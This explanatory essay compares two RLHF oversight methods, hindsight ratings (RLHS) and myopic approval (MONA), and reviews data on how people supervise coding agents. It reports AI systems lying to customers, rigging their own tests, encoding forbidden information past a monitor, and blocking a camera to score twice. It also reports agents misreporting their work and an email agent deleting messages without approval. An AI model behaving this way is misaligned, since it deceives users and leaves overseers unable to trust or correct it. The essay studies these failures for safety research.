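Most people who rate answers for RLHF have to predict the consequences of those answers. Two papers from January 2025 make opposite recommendations about this. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave before learning what they had bought. The assistants learned to make false promises, so Liang and colleagues want raters to see the consequences first. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for how a whole task turned out. The agents learned to rig the result, so Farquhar and colleagues want to keep the consequences out of the reward. Both recommendations can be right, because an agent can manipulate either what the overseer expects or what she later sees.

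### How a label becomes a reward

RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then use labellers' comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction about the labeller:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

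If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 73 percent. If the labeller picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. In the third stage, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A shorter method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

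The reward model therefore learns what labellers expect to be helpful. That works well if the labeller can check the answer immediately, as with an arithmetic problem. But Liang and colleagues point out that the usefulness of advice depends on what the person does next and how that turns out.

### The television without 8K

In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them had it, while an assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

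The first assistant learned this because the customer rates its answer before she gets home and finds out whether it was true. She can't see the specifications, so she has to rely on what the assistant tells her. She prefers an answer that seems to solve her problem to one that leaves her with nothing, and training then makes confident claims of this kind more common.

Suppose a television that meets the customer's requirement is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth −1, and leaving without buying is worth 0. If the assistant's false claim makes her 90 percent sure that the television has 8K, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the assistant tells her the truth, she expects 0, so she rates the lie higher. A more careful customer wouldn't necessarily do better, because her forecast would still depend on information from the assistant.

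### Simulating what happens next

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the assistant talks to a simulated customer, who either picks one of three products or buys nothing. A world model, a language model that predicts what happens next, then generates the result, such as whether the television has 8K. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and chooses the better one only after seeing the results. PPO or DPO uses these choices as it would ordinary labels.

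Mathematically, both kinds of rating average the expected usefulness to the customer, but over different beliefs about the world. Foresight feedback uses the customer's beliefs after the assistant has influenced them in the conversation. Hindsight feedback uses the world model's beliefs, and developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

This is why the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the world model wrongly reports 8K in one case out of five. The lie about the television then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is below the 0 for telling the truth. A more convincing lie may persuade more customers to buy, but it can't improve the reported result.

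Liang and colleagues tried this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had ten categories of product or service, and each case offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the customer could not. For each task, they collected 11,000 comparisons and kept another 1,200 cases for testing. The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the world.

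The measure of usefulness gives 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it divides the price of the cheapest suitable option by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8.

When the shopping assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while usefulness fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to leave without buying anything. When it was trained with hindsight, both measures rose and usefulness ended above zero. This happened even with "partial" hindsight, in which the customer learns only some of what happened, as a real customer would. Immediate ratings also increased satisfaction and reduced usefulness in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight increased usefulness.

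The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the untrained Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average for avoiding made-up statements. After training on shopping alone, it scored 0.43 with immediate ratings and 0.50 with hindsight ratings. The differences in flattery were smaller.

### Two hundred human shoppers

Simulated customers had done all the rating, so Liang and colleagues also tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with an assigned requirement, asked an assistant about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

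| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two assistants. A company that surveyed its customers at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, although that assistant served people far better. Among people who used the first assistant, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how useful the advice had been.

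The gap in usefulness is large and, with about 100 people per assistant, unlikely to be due to sampling error. It is weaker evidence about harder kinds of advice, because people chose from set questions, the assistants' replies had been written in advance, and the success of each purchase depended on a fact that could be checked in the shop's records. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

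Simulated raters may not be a good substitute for people. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which a model saw some of each human buyer's earlier choices and reasons, then predicted which of two options that buyer would choose. The model was right 61.6 percent of the time, too rarely to replace human evaluation. Poor predictions of taste matter little in the 8K example, because everybody dislikes a television that lacks the one feature they asked for. They would matter more if the raters had to weigh a late delivery against a rude reply. Hindsight and outcome bias could also distort such ratings. For instance, raters might favour an assistant that guessed an unspecified feature and happened to be right.

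### Rewarding a forecast one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues were worried about agents that take many steps. They define reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the agent's designers wouldn't want, and multi-step reward hacking as doing so through at least two steps that would not have been enough alone. Disabling a check and then exploiting its absence is an example of the multi-step kind, whereas the false 8K claim takes only one step.

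Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) encourages such plans because it gives an early action credit for everything that follows. At the first step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, and γ a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces all the later rewards with a forecast:

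r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁)

The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. The agent still learns to prepare for later steps, but only where she can see how the preparation would help.

Suppose the online shop's refund agent writes the checklist that the shop will use to grade its decision, and then makes the decision. In this invented example, a thin checklist earns 0.5 because the owner finds it mediocre, but any decision will pass it and earn 1. A thorough checklist earns 0.8, and the decision then earns 0.6 on average. With γ = 1, ordinary RL adds the two rewards, which gives 1.5 for the thin checklist and 1.4 for the thorough one, so the agent learns to write thin checklists. MONA counts only the checklist's own reward at the first step, 0.5 or 0.8, so the agent learns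 to write thorough ones. This works even if the owner doesn't notice that the thin checklist is a trick, as long as she thinks it is the worse checklist.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward that counts towards its training. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but in MONA they stop at the current situation, the current reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick for later, but it still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

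### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Three experiments compared the methods, and both agents in each experiment received the same kind of feedback. The first used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its task resembled the checklist example: the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model graded whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem.

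After about 500 rounds of training, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a function that should sort a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's code passed all ten by returning the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote code that did sort the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good tests. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer. Otherwise it was too good at these problems to learn anything.

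In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

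The MONA agent reached roughly that limit. The ordinary RL agent scored almost perfectly, although the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever flagged anything. The agent had hidden nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the debt burden as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Switching the nationalities across the test set sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score and left the MONA agent's unchanged.

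The monitor's penalty apparently did not cause the hiding, since the agent still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training had already made it less likely to mention nationality openly.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, that ordinary RL produced this trick in 91.5 percent of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

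Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA agent had avoided blocking the camera only because it never discovered that trick. They took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour. They also trained agents to take more of the later rewards into account, and the further ahead those rewards extended, the more often the agents blocked the camera.

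These experiments show fairly convincingly that the mechanism works. They don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere, since the researchers built all three environments to make cheating possible. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried colluding briefly but went back to bidding honestly, as they also did under MONA, so the experiment was inconclusive.

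### What the short view costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained with ordinary RL, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. In the experiments with the loan, the camera and the easy tests, none of the lost reward was worth having, by design, so these experiments can't show how much useful work MONA gives up.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this loss with move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have refused. MONA therefore suits tasks where the measured result is unreliable, unlike Go, where the rules define winning perfectly.

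In theory, the loss depends on how good the overseer's forecasts are. If her approval equals the true value of continuing perfectly from each point, MONA finds the best possible behaviour. If it equals the value of continuing as a particular expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent can also be faster than any human overseer, but it won't learn a strategy whose benefit the overseer can't foresee.

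In practice, the overseer will often be another model, so Heath tested an overseer that has to learn what to approve. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that hasn't learned to push boxes can't use them to cheat. Heath attributes the poor result to training the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It is not yet known whether learned approval still prevents cheating after full training.

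In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time unless even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They recommended more monitoring instead, and intended MONA for agents whose tricks people can no longer detect.

### Approval-directed agents and the price of banning hindsight

MONA's idea of approval goes back to the researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't pursue a goal of its own. Supporters expect its failures to be mild. If the shop owner rates the refund agent's actions carelessly, they expect her to get a careless agent, but not one that works against her to protect a mistaken goal.

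The drawback is that the agent can do no better than the overseer can recognise. In chess, it would play moves that look good to her, whether or not they are good. Suppose past records show that customers who receive a replacement kettle within two days rarely complain. A model could learn this from the data even if the owner would never have guessed it, but an agent that depends on her forecast has no incentive to use it. A competitor who trains on results will have a better agent and may not care much about the risk.

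Recent work suggests that developers are drawn to judging actions after their consequences are known. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains agents with a "hindsight teacher", which judges a recorded action using the instructions and the action's results. The agent learns to choose as the teacher would have chosen at the same point, but without seeing those results. *HINT-SD* (2026) reviews a long run and corrects the specific steps where the agent could have acted differently. In one example, it identified a missing access token for the music service Spotify at step 14 and an undefined variable at step 15, whereas a general summary would only have described the failure. Both methods use hindsight to make agents more capable. Hindsight suits a problem like the missing token because the overseer can understand the correction as soon as she sees it.

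It is also hard to keep hindsight out of advance approval, since people approve of many things simply because similar things worked before. Suppose the refund agent starts to write longer emails, and complaints fall because the link for complaining is now at the bottom, where nobody reads. If the owner knows only that complaints fell, she will naturally begin to approve of long emails. Her forecasts will then rest on a manipulated outcome, and MONA will reward the trick even though she never sees the result of any individual email. Telling her each week which approvals went wrong should improve her predictions, but it would also let manipulated outcomes influence her approval in the same way.

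The usual remedy for the performance lost by rating actions in advance is to improve the overseer. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so she can approve ideas that she would not have had herself, especially if the agent explains them. She can also take her time, because no customer has to wait during training. In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest large forecasting exercises or thousands of hours of research into an action's likely effects. In the comments, Shah also recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many simple mistakes and seems to give the agent little room for a longer scheme.

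### Plans designed to fool the evaluator

Critics object to the whole idea of an agent that aims for high evaluations. They argue that if such an agent turns out as its designers intended, it will care about the evaluation rather than the thing evaluated, and so will search for plans that the evaluator overrates. A smarter evaluator only makes those plans harder to find. For example, a mother might make her son care either about working hard or about her opinion of how hard he works. In the second case he has a reason to deceive her, however well she judges, and that reason gets stronger as he gets cleverer.

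The objection is stronger when the agent has more options. If the refund agent can only pay, refuse or ask, it has few ways to fool the owner, but if it can write three paragraphs in support of each action, some combination of words will probably persuade her of something false. The objection applies to what the agent ends up wanting, though, and not to every use of ratings in training. A rating can also teach a model to value honest work for its own sake, much as praise can teach a child.

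Defenders reply that trying to give an agent good values directly can also fail. If the values are slightly wrong, a capable agent may work against its designers just as hard as one that wants high ratings. Designers also still need to evaluate the agent's behaviour during training to find out whether it has learned the intended values. Defenders also argue that a realistic agent compares two or three plans rather than searching every possible plan for the most deceptive one. This only partly answers the objection, because training can make the agent's first ideas deceptive even if it never searches.

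Shah gave a more practical answer when a commenter asked whether agents would simply learn to fool their judges. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking "Menu" on a restaurant's website when the agent should have clicked "Book", but at the next step she would see the menu and approve of going back. The agent would be slightly inefficient, but not useless. This answer is reasonable for weak agents and honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover an action that causes immediate harm.

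Farquhar and colleagues accept much of the objection. In some runs of the programming experiment, the agent still cheated in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. They recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They also concede that an agent might reason its way to an action that commits it to a plan in later steps, although nothing in the training rewards this.

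The objection seems right about where MONA is weak, but it isn't a reason to rate the outcome instead. An outcome rating is an evaluation too, and a longer task gives the agent more ways to influence it. As one commenter on the blog post argued, it should be easier to fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about one step of it.

### Which kind of manipulation is the greater danger

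In the shopping experiment, the assistant manipulated a forecast. MONA would not have helped, because the lie took a single step and the customer approved of it. In the loan experiment, the agent manipulated an outcome, and showing a rater the excellent results would only have confirmed the reward. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, though they recommend different defaults. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that foresight feedback is safer for future superhuman models if developers deal with single-step tricks in some other way, such as by giving the overseer better help.

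Which method is better for a given task depends on which check the agent can fool more easily. Suppose honest work on a refund is worth 0.6 and a trick is worth 0. Foresight feedback teaches the trick if the agent can persuade the owner to expect more than 0.6 from it, while hindsight feedback teaches it if the measured result averages more than 0.6. If the owner catches 60 percent of bad refunds in her log, training on hindsight feedback would push the agent towards the kinds she misses. Her detection rates a and v from the earlier model are probably too optimistic here, because they describe an agent that isn't learning to avoid her.

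Manipulated forecasts are the greater danger when an assistant gives advice in one reply, knows much more than the person rating it, and can't change the facts its advice will later be checked against, such as the resolution of a television it recommends for a shop. Manipulated outcomes are the greater danger when the agent works for a long time and has some control over how its results are measured, for example by writing its own tests or keeping the log the owner checks for errors. They also become more dangerous as agents become able to find schemes that no overseer would think to look for.

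The refund agent has both problems. It can mislead the owner about what will happen if the shop pays for the kettle, and if it also answers complaints, it can keep unhappy customers out of the figures she uses to judge its work.

### Whether simulated outcomes can guard against both

A rater could judge simulated consequences, so that the agent never affects real ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model finish the job from the agent's summary and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent quickly relearned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, and the fixed copy responded to it without being trained to. Making the agent look only one step ahead did not prevent this, because the reward for that step now included the outcome.

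They rank the ways to produce an approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | What the agent can still exploit |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Mistakes in her forecast |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Mistakes about plans she couldn't have made |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Forecasters who foresee a high score and don't mention that cheating will produce it |
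| She finishes the task in a simulation and uses the score | Hints that lead her to complete the trick without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Nearly everything that ordinary RL can exploit, apart from what the simulation leaves out |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Everything that ordinary RL can exploit |

RLHS is closest to the fourth row, since a simulated customer acts on the assistant's advice and a simulated world supplies the result. The method worked in the shop, but a similar arrangement failed for loans, mainly because the two results measured different things. The customer wanted 8K and the simulation showed whether she got it, so misleading her lowered the score. The loan score counted correct predictions regardless of how the agent made them, so misleading the overseer raised it. A simulation removes the agent's influence over what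 the rater expects, but it doesn't correct a result that leaves out something the rater cares about.

Simulated outcomes can therefore guard against both dangers if the reported result includes the harm and the simulation takes no facts from anything the agent could have altered. Suppose the shop's assistant writes the product pages as well as advising customers. If the simulation takes the resolution from the manufacturer's data sheet, the assistant loses its reward for falsely claiming 8K. But if the simulation uses the product page, the assistant can write "8K" there first, and the rater will see a satisfied customer.

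Both conditions are realistic for a purchase, a booking or a refund to a known card. They are much harder to meet for a month of software development, where the agent creates most of what a simulation would have to read. For that kind of work, a forecast for each step looks safer if the steps are small enough for the overseer to judge. Neither paper tested a task that offered the agent both kinds of trick, so how well the two methods would work together is still a matter of argument.

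## Records of how agents are supervised in use

Overseers can misjudge an agent's plans or its results, and records of real use show how often they question either. These records cover far more work than the experiments do, and the people in them had a stake in the outcome. But researchers did not plant errors in this work, so the records rarely show which actions a careful overseer should have stopped.

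### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent for prompts. Approval may have become more common since then, or the mix of users and commands may have changed.

An approval rate is weak evidence of how well people detect problems. Users would approve 97 percent of commands if 3 percent were unwanted and they caught every one, but also if they rejected 3 percent at random. Careful review is the less likely explanation, because most of the 1,053 testers in the experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

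Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that users scrutinise them more, but a plan may also contain more to object to. For example, if a plan involves 16 separate decisions and users object to 3 percent of them, the same rate as for single actions, they would object to something in 39 percent of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without scrutinising them more closely. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different approach before work starts, while refusing a prompt delays work in progress. And people who ask for a plan probably have harder tasks, or stronger views on how the agent should do them.

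Users who examine plans closely should reject flawed ones much more often than sound ones, but Anthropic's figures don't separate the two. In the plan experiment by He and colleagues, people's trust in a plan was almost unrelated to its quality, and they often made sound plans worse. The 39 percent is therefore good evidence that people use plans to steer an agent towards the approach they prefer, but weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

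Many commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without one. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow every shell command, and another 43 percent allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. Depending on whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, either almost all or about half of the rule-writers set hardly any limits. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

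Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" instead, but they saw only a few prompts, and a working programmer may see hundreds. A rule that a programmer writes to stop the interruptions doesn't reliably show what that programmer considers safe. Anthropic seems to agree, because its automated check, when switched on, ignores the broadest of these rules.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated check in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested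 occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of automatically checked ones.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged 1 percent of both, serious harm would turn up in 63 manual sessions and 24 automatically checked ones. But if they flagged 2.6 percent of the automatically checked sessions, serious harm would turn up in about 62 of them, and the advantage would disappear. The rates could well differ. For instance, an action that the check blocks might still trigger a flag, which would add a harmless session to the flagged total and lower the percentage.

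Users also chose their own mode. Manual approval was the default at the time, and people who switched to the automated check may have been more experienced or may have given the agent longer tasks. More experience would make the check look better than it is, and longer tasks would make it look worse.

If the grading model has the same blind spots as the automated check, it will miss some of the harm that the check let through. It also had to determine what counts as a request, since a user who clicks "approve" on a deletion may never have asked for it. Many users had broad standing rules, so some harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have triggered an approval prompt. The comparison therefore tests manual approval as people set it up in practice. That is what matters for choosing a default, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading prompts.

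Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. If there were 100 of each kind, the gap would be about six sessions against two, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, it would be 63 against 24, which is almost certainly not chance. The gap appeared at every level of severity tested and is in the same direction as the experiment's result, so the automated check probably prevented some harm that users would have let through. We can't tell from these figures how common serious harm is, because nobody graded the sessions that were never flagged.

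### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People tend to move from advance approval towards a veto as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

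Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt. There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. New users start with settings that require approval, so part of the change may just be people finding the setting they wanted. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an exceptionally heavy user and may have worked this way from early on.

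Many interruptions aren't vetoes either. In 32 percent of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns, if the 32 percent share also holds for them.

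Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and step in. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from about 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent closely for that long.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. This is advance approval at a moment the agent chooses, so it works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. For example, one agent estimated the aquarium's youth price when it could have asked.

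The study also examined actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi counted many hard-to-reverse tools, but both findings could hold if agents spend most of their time reading and editing. If software could reliably recognise irreversible actions, a prompt reserved for them would appear about once in 125 actions, which might be rare enough for people to read it.

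Claude made the classifications in this study, including the reasons for interruptions and the estimate of irreversible actions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In a later project that let outside researchers study usage in a similar way, Anthropic found that badly worded questions could lead to conversations being misclassified. It also found that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are more trustworthy because they don't depend on a model's interpretation of what happened.

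### Plans that agents drop

A user who approves an agent's plan and then lets it run relies on the agent to follow that plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tested whether agents do so, using 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. For many of these sessions, they could compare the agent's stated plan, the software's log of its actions and its final message reporting its work. They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

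In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents dropped an average of 27.7 percent of the planned steps. This measure is rough. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another counts as having kept to its plan, because both actions are classed as writing. The model that extracted the plans also sometimes invented steps, which can inflate the figure. In a check by hand, 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the agent's text. Developers had not necessarily approved the plans that agents stated, and agents may follow approved plans more closely.

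Departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35). Dropping a step is often sensible, because an agent learns things from the code that it couldn't have known when it wrote the plan. Some departures may also have caused defects that nobody noticed. Still, an alarm at every departure would interrupt many sessions that developers had no more reason to correct than the others.

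An agent that follows its plan still takes many actions that aren't in the plan. The median plan had six steps, while the median session had 59 actions. When the shop owner approves the morning's plan for forty refunds, she is agreeing to a general approach, so she still needs some control over the individual actions that would be hard to undo. There may be few of these. Of the 355,942 actions in the study, 1,148 matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, or about one for every five sessions. The patterns would miss less obvious cases.

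### Reports that resemble the plan

When an agent finishes its work, its own report is often the first thing a developer reads. Across 5,115 sessions, these reports mentioned only 9.4 percent of the actions in the log. This figure makes the reports look worse than they are, because the median report contained four claims and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about a session of 59 actions therefore couldn't score above 7 percent, and a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. In a more informative test, a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone and scored only 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

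Reports also tended to reflect the plan when the work had departed from it. Suppose the refund agent plans to look up the order, compare the photograph with earlier claims and pay. It skips the comparison, pays, and reports that it checked the claim and refunded £84. This report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtracted each report's fit to the log from its fit to the plan, and found that this score rose as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55).

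Part of that correlation comes from the way the score works. The score can be positive only when an agent departs from its plan, because if it carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports typically did resemble the abandoned plan more than the work the agent did, which is more informative than the correlation. The median score over all sessions was zero, so agents don't generally do this.

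An owner who approved the plan and then reads such a report will find that the two agree. Because the agent wrote both, their agreement is little evidence that it compared the photographs, though she may take it as confirmation. If the agent skipped that step, she could read both the plan and the report without finding out.

Some reports included results that the log didn't support. One listed all tests as passed in a session where no tests had run, and another listed a request to merge the agent's code, though the log had no record of the agent creating one. A reviewer can catch these errors by looking for the event that would have established the result, such as a test run or the payment service's confirmation.

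Another AI model may not do that comparison well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge the claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader considered unsupported, and rejected 7 of the 36 that the reader considered supported. It accepted too many of the agents' claims in this sample, though the sample was not designed to show how often reports are false. Sun and colleagues also found that models misjudged evidence they were given.

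### How developers divide their effort

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Several judged finished work partly by whether the plan had looked good, assuming the agent had followed it. One said of the agent's work after the plan, "I don't care what it does in between". The dropped steps in the later study suggest that this assumption is risky, although that study involved different agents and developers.

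These developers did much of their work before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote instructions for it, argued with it about the design and split large tasks into small ones. They did this partly to make the result easier to review, since a small change affects few files and the developer can test it separately. Advance approval and later review support each other here, because a good plan makes errors in the finished work easier to find.

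Few of the developers watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When they did notice an agent going wrong, the developers often found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it midway.

The developers discussed reviewing finished work the most. Some read every line, particularly when the code belonged to a larger system, but many relied on passing tests or a quick look. Every correction created more to review, since the agent might have changed something else in the process. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

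Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly, so their habits may not be typical. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study, is broader, drawing on 18 interviews and a survey. Its figures in the table come from 107 practitioners, who could report more than one way of overseeing an agent. The usage data come from Claude Code, and mostly from other people.

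| When | What practitioners reported | What the usage data show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the work | 50.5% set limits on the agent | 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands |
| Before a single action | 47.7% read permission requests carefully | Users approve 97% of prompts |
| During the work | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent | Users interrupt 5 to 9% of turns |
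| After the work | 52.3% check the result | No comparable figure |

The two columns are consistent with each other. A person who interrupts one turn in eleven can truthfully report interrupting the agent, and someone can restrict some commands while allowing others. But the survey covered which methods people use, not how consistently they use them. A third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 42 percent said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or too much text.

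The survey also offers some support for reserving prompts for actions with serious consequences. About 77 percent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly all were more comfortable with read-only access. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people do look more carefully.

People who review an agent's work afterwards can also change it instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In Anthropic's project with outside researchers, a Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Someone who rewrites a draft has to read it, so rewriting is a more demanding check than clicking "accept". It works only for output that a person has yet to use, not for actions the agent has already taken.

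### An instruction that the agent lost

Advance approval can fail because the agent doesn't wait for it, as happened in an incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that she had asked OpenClaw, a personal agent, to go through her email and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she agreed. The agent started deleting messages anyway. She wrote to it from her phone to make it stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

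By her account, the same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation outgrew the model's working memory. The software then condensed the earlier part into a summary and lost the instruction to wait. This is her own explanation, and one incident can't show how often instructions are lost this way, but the problem is a known weakness of long sessions.

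Yue thought she had set up advance approval, but only a sentence in the conversation enforced it. Once that sentence was gone, the agent would continue unless she stopped it, which left her with only a veto. A permission prompt built into the harness would have survived, because the software requires approval whether or not the instruction is still in the conversation. Letting the agent read messages but not delete them would have been safer still, and would have been enough for a task that only called for suggestions.

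Testing the agent on a small inbox gave her a reason to trust it, but could not reveal a fault that appears only with a large one. The shop owner would make the same mistake if she tried her refund agent on ten requests and then gave it a year's backlog.

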